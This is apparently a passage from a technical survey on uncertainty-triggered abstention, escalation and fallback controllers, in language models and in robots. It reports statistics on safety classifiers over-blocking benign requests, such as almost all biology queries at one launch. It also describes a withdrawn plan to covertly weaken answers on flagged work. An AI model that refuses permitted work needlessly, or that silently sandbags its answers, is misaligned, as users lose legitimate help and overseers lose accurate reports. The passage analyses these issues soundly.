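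This result also weakens the incentive argument, at least for small models, because changing the reward did not change behaviour as expected scores would predict. Zhang and colleagues cite work that attributes this to training, during which the signals that should adjust the abstention rate fade. The same result would occur if few of the models' answers had a 25% to 75% chance of being right.

Training a model to judge its own ability can also damage that ability. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned six models to output only a decision to solve a problem or delegate it. On average, the models kept 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. With reinforcement learning, they kept about 100% in both.

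A model can abstain at the right overall rate but on the wrong problems. One of Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its decisions on individual problems were wrong. After reinforcement learning, that fell to 12%.

### Unanswerable, underspecified and outdated questions

SimpleQA and the datasets in Zhang and colleagues' study consist of questions with known answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including many that a model should not answer directly. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, explained what was wrong with the question or gave only a partial answer. A language model made these judgements and was right in 88% of the cases that people checked. The main measure was recall, the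 share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

The models did best on questions that nobody can answer, such as how many planets in the galaxy have life, and their recall on one set was almost perfect. Confidence signals are well suited to such questions because there is no established answer for repeated samples to agree on.

An underspecified question leaves out something that the answer depends on. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. A model that assumes a 10-kilogram dog will answer 50 milligrams. Every sample may agree, so a risk signal such as semantic entropy can stay low even if the dose is wrong. The model should ask for the dog's weight. Abstention recall was near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. A controller could look for missing information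 by checking whether the answer changes under different plausible assumptions. Kalai and colleagues' theory does not cover these cases, because in it whether an answer is an error depends only on the question and the answer.

Outdated answers need another kind of check. If a country has changed its prime minister since the model's training data ended, a question about who holds the office still looks normal and the data may consistently support the old name, so the model may give it with high confidence. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, the more accurate models tended to abstain less often when the answer had changed since training. A controller can instead compare the current date with the end of the training data and look up any fact that may have changed in between.

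### The effect of reasoning training

AbstentionBench also shows that a model can become better at solving problems while becoming worse at recognising when it should not answer. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters hardly improved abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average.

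The loss extended to mathematics and science, the subjects developers had trained these models for. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed essential facts from standard test problems, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer. When s1.1 had more tokens for reasoning, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

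The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models often fail to abstain even when their internal states indicate that a problem is unsolvable. A controller could therefore check the reasoning text for doubt or use a probe to read the internal states. But when Kirichenko and colleagues also counted doubts in the reasoning text as abstentions, more of the abstentions were mistaken, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to question its own work.

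Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is rewarding definite, checkable answers. They tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model from each stage of training. Abstention improved in most categories during training on example answers and human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This fits the argument that models learn to guess when only right answers earn a reward. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in mistaken abstentions.

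The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so its results are better evidence about the effects of training methods than about current products. The newer models in the SimpleQA test still guessed too often when the scoring favoured caution, but that test contains no deliberately unanswerable questions.

### Too much abstention

Over-abstention means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. In the SimpleQA test, the consistency check made Gemini 3 Pro withhold another 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about a third of the newly withheld answers were right. For GPT-5, about a fifth were right. The check is worth using for Gemini 3 Pro only if avoiding an error is worth more than about half as much as giving a right answer. For GPT-5, the threshold is about a quarter.

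About 16% of the answers that TruthRL withheld had been right before training. At that rate, a system that answers 56 of every 100 questions would lose about 7 right answers by withholding the other 44. A model that abstains often can also still be unreliable. After UCPO training, Qwen3-8B answered only 17% of Natural Questions, and 35% of those answers were wrong. The original model with a semantic entropy threshold had an error rate of 18% at the same coverage.

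Kirichenko and colleagues measured over-abstention by precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found that precision was generally high. But precision falls when fewer questions call for abstention, so it would be lower in ordinary use if such questions are rarer there than in the benchmark.

Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a warning by Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that users might leave ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions. This is a prediction rather than an observed result. Xing also expects more cautious systems to cost more to run.

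How much an abstention burdens the user also depends on what the system offers instead of an answer. The dog's owner gets no help from a bare "I don't know", but has to send only one more message if the system explains the calculation and asks for the dog's weight.

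## Escalating to more computation or another model

When an answer is uncertain, a system can run more of its network, reason for longer, look up information or pass the question to a stronger model instead of immediately declining to answer. All of these take time and money, so the controller needs to estimate both how likely the first answer is to be wrong and how likely the extra effort is to correct it.

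### Early exit

An early exit saves computation inside a single network. Engineers attach small classifiers, called exit heads, to some of the intermediate layers. Each head turns the features at its layer into class probabilities, and the network stops at the first head whose risk signal is below a threshold. Suppose a network has 24 layers, with heads after layers 8 and 16. If 50% of inputs leave at the first head, 30% at the second and 20% run to the end, the average input uses

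0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 24 = 13.6 layers

which is 43% less than the full network. The saving in time is usually smaller. Graphics processors handle many inputs together, and one hard input can keep a whole batch waiting.

Text generation complicates early exit, because each new token uses the results that every layer computed for the earlier tokens. If an earlier token exited at layer 8, its results for layers 9 to 24 are missing, and the system has to approximate them or go back and compute them.

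Engineers can set the thresholds without labelled data by using the full network's output as the reference. If 299 independent test inputs exit early and all get the same answer the full network would give, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of early-exit answers differ from the full network's. This bound does not cover errors that the full network makes too. After a distribution shift, an input that the first head gets wrong with high confidence never reaches the layers that might have corrected the answer.

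### A cheap model backed by a strong one

A cascade does the same with separate models. The cheap model answers first, and the controller escalates the question to a strong model if the risk signal is too high. If the cheap model costs c₁ per question, the strong one costs c₂, and the controller escalates a share e of the questions, then

cost per question = c₁ + e · c₂

error rate = (1 − e) · r_kept + e · r_strong

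where r_kept is the cheap model's error rate on the questions it keeps and r_strong is the strong model's error rate on the ones it receives.

In an invented example with 1,000 questions, a weak model uses 1 unit of compute per question and a strong model uses 20. The weak model gets 200 questions wrong. The controller escalates the 300 questions with the highest risk signal, which include 140 of those errors. The strong model corrects 103 of them, but it also gets 8 questions wrong that the weak model had right.

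| System | Total cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 1,000 | 200 |
| Strong model for a random 30%, cheap model for the rest | 6,700 | 160 |
| Cascade that escalates 30% | 7,000 | 105 |
| Cascade that escalates 60% | 13,000 | 81 |
| Strong model only | 20,000 | 66 |

Much of the improvement over the weaker model comes from using the strong model on some questions. The signal's own contribution is the drop from 160 errors with the random split to 105. Using the strong model more has diminishing returns, with the first 6,000 units removing 95 errors and the next 6,000 removing 24.

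Of the 105 errors that remain at 30% escalation, 60 are confident errors by the weaker model that the controller never escalated. Replacing the stronger model with a perfect one would still leave those 60. To remove them, the engineer has to improve the risk estimate or the weaker model, or escalate more often.

Confident errors can also make a worsening cascade look better to an operator who monitors only costs and escalations. Suppose users start asking about a product released after the cheap model was trained, and the model answers 100 of these questions wrongly with high confidence. The share of escalated questions falls from 30% to 27%, and the average cost falls from 7.0 to 6.5 units per question, but the error rate rises from 10.5% to 18.6%. One safeguard is to send a small random sample of the unescalated questions to the strong model and count the disagreements, although this misses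 errors that both models share.

The cheap model's confidence is not quite the right signal, because it ignores what the strong model can do. If a wrong answer costs L, escalation is worthwhile when

(p_strong − p_cheap) · L > c₂

where each p is a model's probability of being right. With L = 100 and c₂ = 20, the strong model has to be more than 20 percentage points more likely to be right. A question on which the cheap model has a probability of 0.50 and the strong one 0.55 should stay where it is. A question with 0.75 and 0.98 should go up, even though the cheap model is more confident about it. Ambiguous questions often fall into the first group, since a stronger model cannot recover information that the question leaves out. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Jitkrittum and colleagues that confidence-based escalation is optimal only when the confidence score captures everything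 relevant to the choice.

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. This saves the computation of a first attempt but gives the router less information to base its choice on. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to route this way, by assessing whether to solve a problem itself or delegate it.

### Longer reasoning

A single model can also spend more effort on some questions than on others. One simple method samples answers until one of them is two votes ahead. Suppose there are two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. The final answer is then right with probability

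p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

and the method needs 2 / (p² + (1 − p)²) samples on average. For p = 0.8 it is right 94% of the time and uses 2.9 samples. A majority vote of exactly three samples costs about the same and is right 90% of the time. The adaptive method does better because it stops after two samples when they agree and saves its effort for the cases where they differ.

For p = 0.3, however, the final answer is right only 16% of the time, about half as often as a single sample. More computation helps when the model tends towards the right answer and hurts when it tends towards a wrong one, and agreement among samples looks the same in both cases.

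Current assistants leave much of this decision to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, has one version that decides whether to reason before responding and another that varies how long it reasons. A separate router still picks the version for each query, as Simon Willison explains in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, always adjusts how deeply it reasons based on the prompt. *Behold Mythos!* reports that users can also choose among five effort levels.

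Kirichenko and colleagues found with s1.1 that longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model more willing to abstain. A controller that responds to uncertainty with more reasoning therefore still needs a rule for what to do if the model is still uncertain afterward.

### Retrieval

A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, which more reasoning cannot do. The simplest controller has the model draft an answer, then searches if any token's probability is below a threshold. It can repeat this for each sentence of a long answer. Confident errors are again the weak point, because the controller will not search if the model assigns high probability to an outdated fact.

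A search raises a second question, which is how much of the result to use. With too few documents the model may miss the one that matters, and with too many it may pick up something irrelevant. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, let the model decide when to search and use conformal prediction to decide how many documents to keep. Their controller works as follows:

1. Turn the search engine's scores into probabilities with the softmax function.
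2. Add up the probabilities from the best document downwards.
3. Stop when the total reaches a threshold, and give the model the documents counted so far.

With a threshold of 0.8, a search whose top documents have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 returns two documents. A search with more evenly spread probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 returns four. Zhu and colleagues used 239 queries to set the threshold so that the returned documents would include the right one at least 80% of the time.

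They also changed the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to search. Attempts in which the model had little confidence in its final answer counted half as much in training, so lucky guesses were reinforced less. A smoothed version of adaptive conformal inference adjusted the confidence threshold as the model changed.

On seven sets of factual questions, Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer 46.4% of the time with the full method. Two earlier ways of training a model to search, Search-R1 and Search-R2, scored 40.0% and 44.6%. Almost all of the lead over Search-R2 came from questions that require several facts (40.7% against 37.5%). On questions that require only one, the two methods scored nearly the same (54.1% and 54.0%). These results do not separate the effect of choosing documents from the effect of the new training.

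The 80% figure is also uncertain. The calibration queries came from two of the seven datasets, and another language model had split their complex questions into simpler ones. In use, the trained model writes its own queries, which may differ enough from the calibration queries to break the guarantee.

### When a separate decision for each input is worthwhile

A controller that judges every input separately has the most freedom, but it also needs the most data to use that freedom well. Jiang and colleagues sort controllers into four classes, each of which includes everything the previous one can do:

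- A fixed action treats every input alike.
- A partition router sorts inputs into a few groups and chooses one action per group.
- A per-input controller learns a rule that can treat any two inputs differently.
- A prior-gated controller first consults outside information that the simpler controllers lack. It follows that information when it is decisive and otherwise uses one of the simpler controllers.

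A flexible controller trained on a few hundred examples may learn distinctions that exist only in the sample, although a larger class of controllers can never do worse with unlimited data.

To estimate how many examples are enough, Jiang and colleagues consider a controller that sends the share q of inputs with the least reliable answers to a fallback. Let a right answer have loss L_r, a wrong one L_w and the fallback L_a. The controller helps if the share of wrong answers among the inputs it sends is greater than

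m = (L_a − L_r) / (L_w − L_r)

If the three losses are 0, 1 and 0.7, then m is 0.7, and more than 70% of the answers it replaces must have been wrong. The number of examples needed to tell, with confidence 1 − δ, whether the controller helps or hurts is about

n = 2α(1 − α) · ln(2/δ) / (q · β²)

where α is the signal's AUROC and β = α − m is its margin above break-even. With α = 0.75, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, a fallback loss of 0.7 leaves a margin of 0.05 and requires about 1,840 examples. If the fallback loss were 0.55, the margin would be 0.2 and about 115 examples would do. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

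The table compares this requirement with the average loss of the best controller in each of the first three classes. The loss combines wrong answers, the harm they might do and a penalty for the action taken. A-OKVQA tests models on questions about pictures.

| Test | Examples available | Examples needed | Fixed action | Partition router | Per-input controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 920 | 23 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.897 |
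| A-OKVQA | 1,145 | 45 | 0.414 | 0.390 | 0.381 |
| FOLIO | 203 | 1,898 | 0.752 | 0.720 | 0.755 |

On FOLIO, the router still helped even though the data fell far short of the requirement, because it only has to find the best action for each group. To calculate its gain over the fixed action, multiply each group's share of inputs by how much the best action lowers the loss there, then add the results. One group with a clearly better action is enough to produce a gain. For example, if a fifth of the inputs belong to a group where another action lowers the loss by 0.15, and the fixed action is best everywhere else, the gain is 0.03.

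A prior-gated controller did best on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images. As outside information, it used the text that a character-recognition program had read from the image.

The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that the share of wrong answers among the escalated inputs is at least as high as the AUROC, which is often false when the base model is fairly accurate. In the cascade example, the signal had an AUROC of about 0.77, but only 47% of the escalated answers were wrong. The FOLIO result is also less certain than the figures suggest, because Jiang and colleagues measured how much the losses varied across different splits of the same 203 examples, not how much they would vary with 203 new ones.

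They recommend choosing the class by cross-validation, which means fitting each candidate on part of the data and comparing them on the rest. They prove a limit on how much worse the chosen class can be than the best one. For a dataset the size of FOLIO, that limit is more than 80% of the largest possible loss, so it offers little assurance. The practical advice still makes sense. An engineer with only a few hundred labelled examples should try a fixed action and a coarse router before anything finer.

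### Assistants that change model when a classifier flags a request

Several widely used assistants use the same control loop to switch models in the middle of a conversation, but their signal estimates the risk of misuse or of harm to the user rather than extrapolation. A classifier can therefore flag a question that the model would answer perfectly and pass one that is far outside the model's training data.

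In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the company had begun testing this. He said the system could switch to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 made for such conversations, for one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of acute distress and was now applying it to sensitive topics in general.

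OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, switches to a less capable model rather than a more capable one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how this works for GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 model and the first that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced both, and their arrangements may differ.

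Anthropic did something similar when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, but adds extra safeguards. At launch, when a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

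The rules have since changed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Flagged requests about biology, chemistry or developing frontier language models now go to the newer Opus 5. When a user tries to extract the model's reasoning, the system blocks the request instead of sending it to another model.

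| System | What the classifier looks for | Model that takes over | How long the switch lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Sensitive or emotional topics | A reasoning model or a special GPT-5 | One message |
| Codex, February 2026 | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 | For affected accounts, until the user gains trusted access |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | Risky requests in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and frontier AI development | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |

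In Hobbs and colleagues' terms for machines, ChatGPT's switch is unlatched, while Codex's and Claude's are latched. Latching makes a false alarm more disruptive. A Claude user who switches back may trigger the same classifier again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

The fallback model can have safeguards of its own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 hands dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, which itself hands some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. This reverses a cascade, since the controller moves risky requests to models that can do less with them.

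### False positives

The text of a request often does not reveal what the user intends, even if the model reads it perfectly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone who wants to repair the software or someone who wants to break into it.

Missing a harmful request is also much worse than switching needlessly. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the reasoning behind Chow's rule implies flagging any request with more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests just above that threshold are harmless, and harmful requests are rare overall, so most alarms will be false even if the classifier is accurate.

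Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block although they are probably benign, and reports that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company published this on 30 June, as it prepared to restore access to the model after suspending it because of US export controls. Anthropic also added a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

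At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all biology queries. As with the accuracy gaps between groups, a system can perform well on average and still hardly work for some of its users.

When a classifier stops Fable 5 from answering, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. With this fallback, Fable 5 got 93.18% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in a test by the evaluation company Vals AI that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of the questions after a classifier blocked Fable 5. The same change made almost no difference on the company's overall index (75.14% against 74.92%). Blocking the GPQA questions protected nobody, since they were exam questions, but the test shows that false alarms lose far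 fewer correct answers when another capable model takes over than when the system refuses.

Anthropic then narrowed the classifiers. For biology, it rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Users can now ask about lab results and symptoms, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. With Fable 5.1, in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Both figures measure how often the classifiers intervene, not whether they now miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still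 generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user did not write can set off a false alarm. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, so users may pay for a false alarm. It does this in the categories where it says false positives are rarest, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

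Both companies also use information about the person making the request. OpenAI lets users verify their identity to regain access to the stronger model, and Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and life-science work. For its Opus models, Anthropic also considers signals of an account's trustworthiness. Using this information addresses the ambiguity better than a more accurate reading of the text could, but it shuts out legitimate users who cannot or do not want to be verified.

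### Visible and invisible safeguards

Anthropic first planned to hide one of Fable 5's safeguards from users. When a classifier detected work on developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The original system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed the possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adjusting a few of its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

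The company imposed the restriction because Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues that enforcing the ban through classifiers avoids helping those most willing to break it. Secrecy could make such a safeguard harder to defeat, because a rival that receives a notice learns that the system has caught its request.

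The reaction was quick and hostile. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics thought a tool should either do what someone asks or say that it will not. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

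Hiding the response also weakens the controller. Users who do not know that a classifier has fired cannot report a false positive, so the company loses a source of evidence about its errors. They also do not know to try another model, and a researcher who tests Fable 5 on such tasks may record a deliberately weakened answer as the best it can do. Even a very small share of affected traffic can create doubt about many other answers, since a user whose code fails cannot tell whether the safeguard was responsible.

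Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The spokesperson added that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8. Developers using Anthropic's API would get a refusal with a stated reason, and could set up a fallback themselves.

A milder version of the problem had appeared in Codex in February. One user in *Ask HN* (2026) noticed that the assistant had become slower and felt different, and found from its logs that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI had then added notices only to a test version of its command-line program and was still adding them elsewhere.

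Anthropic made the switch visible, but commentators disagreed about the restriction itself. Mowshowitz considered the aim legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase its lead by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Anthropic has kept the restriction in its later Fable models and extended it to Opus 5.5, with a notice each time the model changes.

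## Switching to a backup controller in robots and machines

A car or robot arm keeps moving while a backup controller takes over, unlike a chatbot, which can pause. The backup has to start from whatever position and speed the learned controller has reached, and from some of these it can no longer prevent an accident. Safety therefore depends on both when the switch happens and how good the backup is.

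### The Simplex architecture

In a Simplex system, the trusted backup must take over from the advanced controller while the machine's state is still recoverable. The state is the set of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its position and speed, and it is recoverable if the backup could take over at that moment and keep the machine safe from then on. A car heading for a wall 10 metres away at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but its state is no longer recoverable.

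The system repeats these steps:

1. Sensors measure the state, and the advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates which states the machine could reach before the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the machine carries out the command.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over, while the current state is still recoverable.

A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. This argument assumes nothing about how the advanced controller chooses its commands.

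*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) puts the safety argument in a form that a proof-checking program can verify. Engineers then have to prove that their particular machine starts in an acceptable state, that the backup can still save it when the monitor detects a problem, and that the backup keeps it safe from then on. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates the proofs that the monitor checks often enough and that the system recovers within a fixed time.

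### A braking example

The car from the earlier examples brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Suppose its learned controller can accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the distance to an obstacle every half second. In the worst case, the car accelerates fully until the next check and only then brakes. The learned controller may continue only if

gap ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

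where v is the speed, T the time between checks, a the highest acceleration and b the braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, the car could cover 10.5 metres before the next check and reach 22 metres per second. It would then need 30.25 metres to stop, so the required gap is 40.75 metres.

A monitor that ignored the delay would require a gap of only 25 metres, so it would let the learned controller continue at 26 metres. Half a second later, the car could be 15.5 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 22 metres per second. Even with full braking, it would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. Checking every tenth of a second would reduce the required gap to 28 metres.

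Slagel and colleagues prove the safety of a similar car that drives towards a wall. Their proof treats the learned controller as a black box and needs only a limit on its acceleration. They found the longest time allowed between checks while working on the proof.

The guarantee also depends on how quickly the car can brake. If rain halves the deceleration, a car at 22 metres per second needs 60.5 metres to stop. A monitor designed for dry roads could hand over to the backup controller only 30.25 metres from an obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 16 metres per second.

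*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an inaccurate model on a small delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering commands to create failures. The monitor predicted where the robot would be after one control step of 0.05 seconds. The robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 simulations that used the monitor's own equations. With the same setting, the real robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 metres from the path.

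The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting 15 steps ahead kept the real robot within 0.7 metres in every test, but this margin came from trial and error, not from the proof. The monitor then supervised a neural network on an urban track, predicting 12 steps ahead. In three runs, the robot deviated by at most 0.41 metres, and the backup controller took over briefly about once per run.

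### Making more states recoverable

If engineers underestimate the set of recoverable states, the monitor switches away from the better controller too early. One remedy is to provide several backups and accept a command if any of them could recover from the resulting state. Jäger and colleagues combined a slow backup that could recover from more states with a faster one. In simulation, the robot drifted an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the monitor switched, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the two backups alone. On the real robot, with a horizon of 10 steps, the combination broke the 1-metre limit three times, while neither backup alone broke it. The violations occurred when the system changed to the faster backup during a recovery.

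Another approach checks the backup's plan while the machine is running, so that nobody has to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, store a safe plan at all times and update it as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup writes a sequence of commands that starts with this one and should end safely, for example with the car parked at the roadside.
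3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If it is safe, it replaces the stored plan.
4. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
5. The machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

The machine stays safe even if both controllers produce faulty output, provided that the first plan was safe and the monitor's simulation is correct. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also keep the machine safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the monitor never overrides the advanced controller if that controller proposes only recoverable commands and the other parts work as well as possible. They tested the design on 15 simulated F-16 aircraft that had to cross a circle under neural network control. Two aircraft collided without the monitor, while all of them stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

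*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for the latest moment when the backup controller could still take over. The method simulates 1,000 runs with random disturbances for each of up to 50 possible switching times. It counts the runs that fail or come close to failing and uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system then adopts the latest switching time whose bound is below the limit, or keeps its previous switching time if none passes.

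In a simulation, a vehicle that could not stop had to steer around two obstacles. With a 10% limit on failures, the switching method kept the vehicle safe in 96% of 25 runs, compared with 16% for an earlier version that simulated only one run per switching time. It used the backup controller 17% of the time, compared with 3% for the earlier version. The test used a known size for the shift between simulated and actual disturbances, but this is rarely known in practice. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the risk adds up over a long journey.

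When Cherenson and colleagues set the risk limit to 1%, the vehicle used the backup all the time and never reached its goal, because they ran too few simulations to show that any switching time was safe enough. They reserved half of the permitted risk for the backup itself, which left about 0.5%. With the correction for 50 candidate switching times and the confidence they required, 1,000 simulations without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.85%. They would have needed at least about 1,700 simulations per candidate.

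*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) also certifies only the recovery mode and does not restrict the main controller as long as a certified switch to recovery remains possible. The model's equations therefore have to describe the machine well only while it recovers.

### Physical state or model uncertainty

All of these monitors base the switch on the machine's physical state. A controller can instead switch when the learned model is uncertain, for example when the members of an ensemble disagree.

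The safety guarantee of a physical trigger depends on the sensors, the equations and the backup controller, so it offers little protection if the sensor data come from a learned model that is extrapolating. If a camera system estimates a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 30, the car can crash even though the monitor's calculation is correct.

An uncertainty trigger can at best offer a statistical guarantee, such as catching 90% of failures in conditions like those used for calibration. It also doesn't guarantee that the backup will take over in time. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, an alarm that first sounds 20 metres from an obstacle is correct but too late for braking to prevent a collision. The advantage of an uncertainty trigger is that designers don't have to describe every danger in advance, which is difficult for tasks such as gripping glassware.

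Fallback-safe predictive control, introduced in 2023, combines the two approaches. It builds on model predictive control, in which a machine plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first, then plans again. The planner uses the learned perception system for its normal route, but it accepts a command only if the machine could still reach a safe recovery area without that system. A separate monitor triggers the recovery plan when it detects perception errors larger than the planner can tolerate.

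Suppose a drone's fallback is to land without its cameras. It must not come down on a road or in trees, so the planner adjusts the route slightly to keep clear ground within reach. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second and can hold its course for six seconds without cameras, there must always be clear ground within 60 metres along its course. A trigger based only on uncertainty might activate at the right time and still leave the drone over a forest with no clear ground within reach.

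The monitor's threshold comes from conformal prediction, so its error rate holds only if new flights resemble the calibration flights. The recovery plan protects against late alarms only if the perception error stays within the limit that the planner allows for.

### A robot chemist

In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty to supervise a robot arm that handles laboratory glassware. They used a program to generate 4,000 demonstrations from 10 human ones, then trained up to 15 neural networks to imitate them, each on a random quarter of the set. The arm follows the average of the networks' commands, and the risk signal is the variance of those commands.

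Some actions, such as grasping, are uncertain even in successful runs, so the system does not react to a single high value. It compares the variance of each part of the command with the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of values from successful runs. It flags a part if the variance reaches this threshold at least 8 times in a window of 9 or 10 steps. If more than two parts are flagged, a slower backup program that follows fixed rules takes over.

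Jones and colleagues chose the number 8 by its F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real. Reacting to a single high value scored 0.67, the same as a detector would get by flagging every run if half of them failed. Requiring 8 high values raised the score to between 0.87 and 0.91. They tuned this number on both failed and successful runs, although the networks learned only from successful ones.

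The table shows success rates in 300 simulated attempts per task, with the strictest of the three thresholds.

| Task | One network | Average of 10 networks | 10 networks with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a vial or beaker | 75.7% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Move it to another instrument | 67.7% | 69.0% | 96.3% |
| Insert a vial into a rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 67.3% |

Most of the gain in lifting came from averaging the networks, and most of the gain in moving objects came from the backup. But the experiment did not test the rule-based backup on its own. If the backup alone succeeds 97% of the time at moving objects, then the only advantage of switching over using the backup throughout that task is speed.

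The vial-insertion task shows the limits of the uncertainty signal. Sometimes a vial sat slightly wrong in the rack while the networks still agreed, so the backup never took over. In other attempts, the robot released a tilted vial, which toppled, and no controller could then complete the task. Switching reduced drops and bad tilts in the other tasks but not in this one. In the lifting task, the backup sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. The team also ran the system on a real arm, but only to move objects, and reported no success rate.

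### A power network controller

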